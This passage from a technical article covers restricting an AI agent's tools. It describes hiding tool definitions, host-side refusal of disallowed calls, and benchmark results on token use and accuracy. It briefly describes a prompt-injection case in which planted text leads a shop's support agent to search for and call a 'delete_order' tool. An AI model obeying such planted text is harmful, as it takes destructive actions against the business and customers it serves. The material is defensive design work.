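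Gating also leaves the agent with few alternatives when a tool fails. This may help with a temporary error, because the agent can only retry the tool it has. For longer outages, *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), an earlier paper on the same approach without the risk check, suggests adding fallback tools after a failure. Those tools should have no more authority than the one that failed.

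The shop can avoid most of this by leaving `admin_adjust_balance` out of the agent's tools, since no customer conversation needs it. It can also have the host retry failed lookups, but not refunds, before passing the error to the model, which removes one common trigger for escalation.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

Hiding a tool means leaving its definition out of what the model reads. This makes a call less likely, but the model can still name the tool, so the host also has to check each call. This simplified code does both:

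```python
allowed = tools_for_step(state)
call = model.next_call(messages, tools=allowed)
if call.name not in allowed:
    refuse(call)
else:
    run(call)
```

Passing `tools=allowed` to the model hides the other tools. The `if` check enforces the limit whatever the model writes. Iyer and Babu explicitly assume such a check in their guarantee. An agent that can run commands can bypass the host, so the service behind the tool also has to refuse disallowed requests.

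Some products hide tools only to save space in the model's context. Anthropic's Tool Search Tool lets a model start with one search tool and load other definitions when it needs them. The model still has access to the full library. If the shop put `delete_order` in that library, planted text could lead the agent to search for and call it. To prevent this, the shop would have to remove the tool from the library or refuse the call.

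If the host refuses calls to a tool the model can still see, the agent wastes a turn on a call that can't succeed and may then look for another way to do the same thing. Yang and colleagues tested temporary errors, not refusals, so their results don't show how often that would happen. Using the same list to hide tools and refuse calls avoids most of these wasted calls. The host should also log any call to a hidden tool, since it may be a sign of prompt injection.

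### What a smaller tool set does to performance

Hiding tools can reduce an agent's token use and improve its accuracy, apart from any effect on safety. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 MCP tools, loading every definition before work began used about 77,000 tokens, compared with 8,700 when the model searched for tools. In internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5, which had less room to improve.

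GitHub reduced Copilot's default tools in VS Code from 40 to 13 and added software that groups tools and selects relevant ones. On two coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, these changes together raised success rates by 2 to 5 percentage points. Responses were also 400 milliseconds faster on average. GitHub was testing its own product.

*The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three systems for agents that work on websites. Simply giving the agents tools generally increased token use, especially in the system with a very large tool library, and only one of the three systems needed fewer steps per task with tools.

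A short list helps only if it contains the right tool. Babu and Iyer gave four models 102 simulated tasks under several ways of choosing tools:

| Tools shown at each step | Tasks completed | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| Ten, by keyword | 72% | 5,039 |
| Five, by keyword | 61% | 4,407 |
| The next one needed | 99% | 2,405 |

The keyword search saved about four-fifths of the tokens, but it could leave out a tool that the task needed and keep others that merely sounded relevant. The 99% is optimistic for real work because the software had each task's goal and accurate descriptions of every tool. The benefit also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks when it could see all the tools and 94% when it could see only the next one. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 visible, so the benefit for that model was mainly saving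 tokens.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, separated the two effects. They ranked 370 functions by how well their text matched each of 120 requests, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick one from the top of the list. In one version, a small learned program decided how many functions to show:

| Functions shown | Needed function is on the list | Model picks it when it's there | Correct overall |
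|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The model chose better from shorter lists, but those lists more often left out the function it needed. Lists of five functions gave the best overall result, by a small margin. The test did not check whether the model filled in the arguments correctly.

The shop's support agent has only three tools, so it has little to gain from a shorter list. An agent connected to several large servers could gain much more, but the shop should count how often the shorter list omits a needed tool before using it with customers. Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a similar check, in which Copilot's developers test most changes both on sets of tasks and with real users to confirm that the success rate holds or improves while token use falls.
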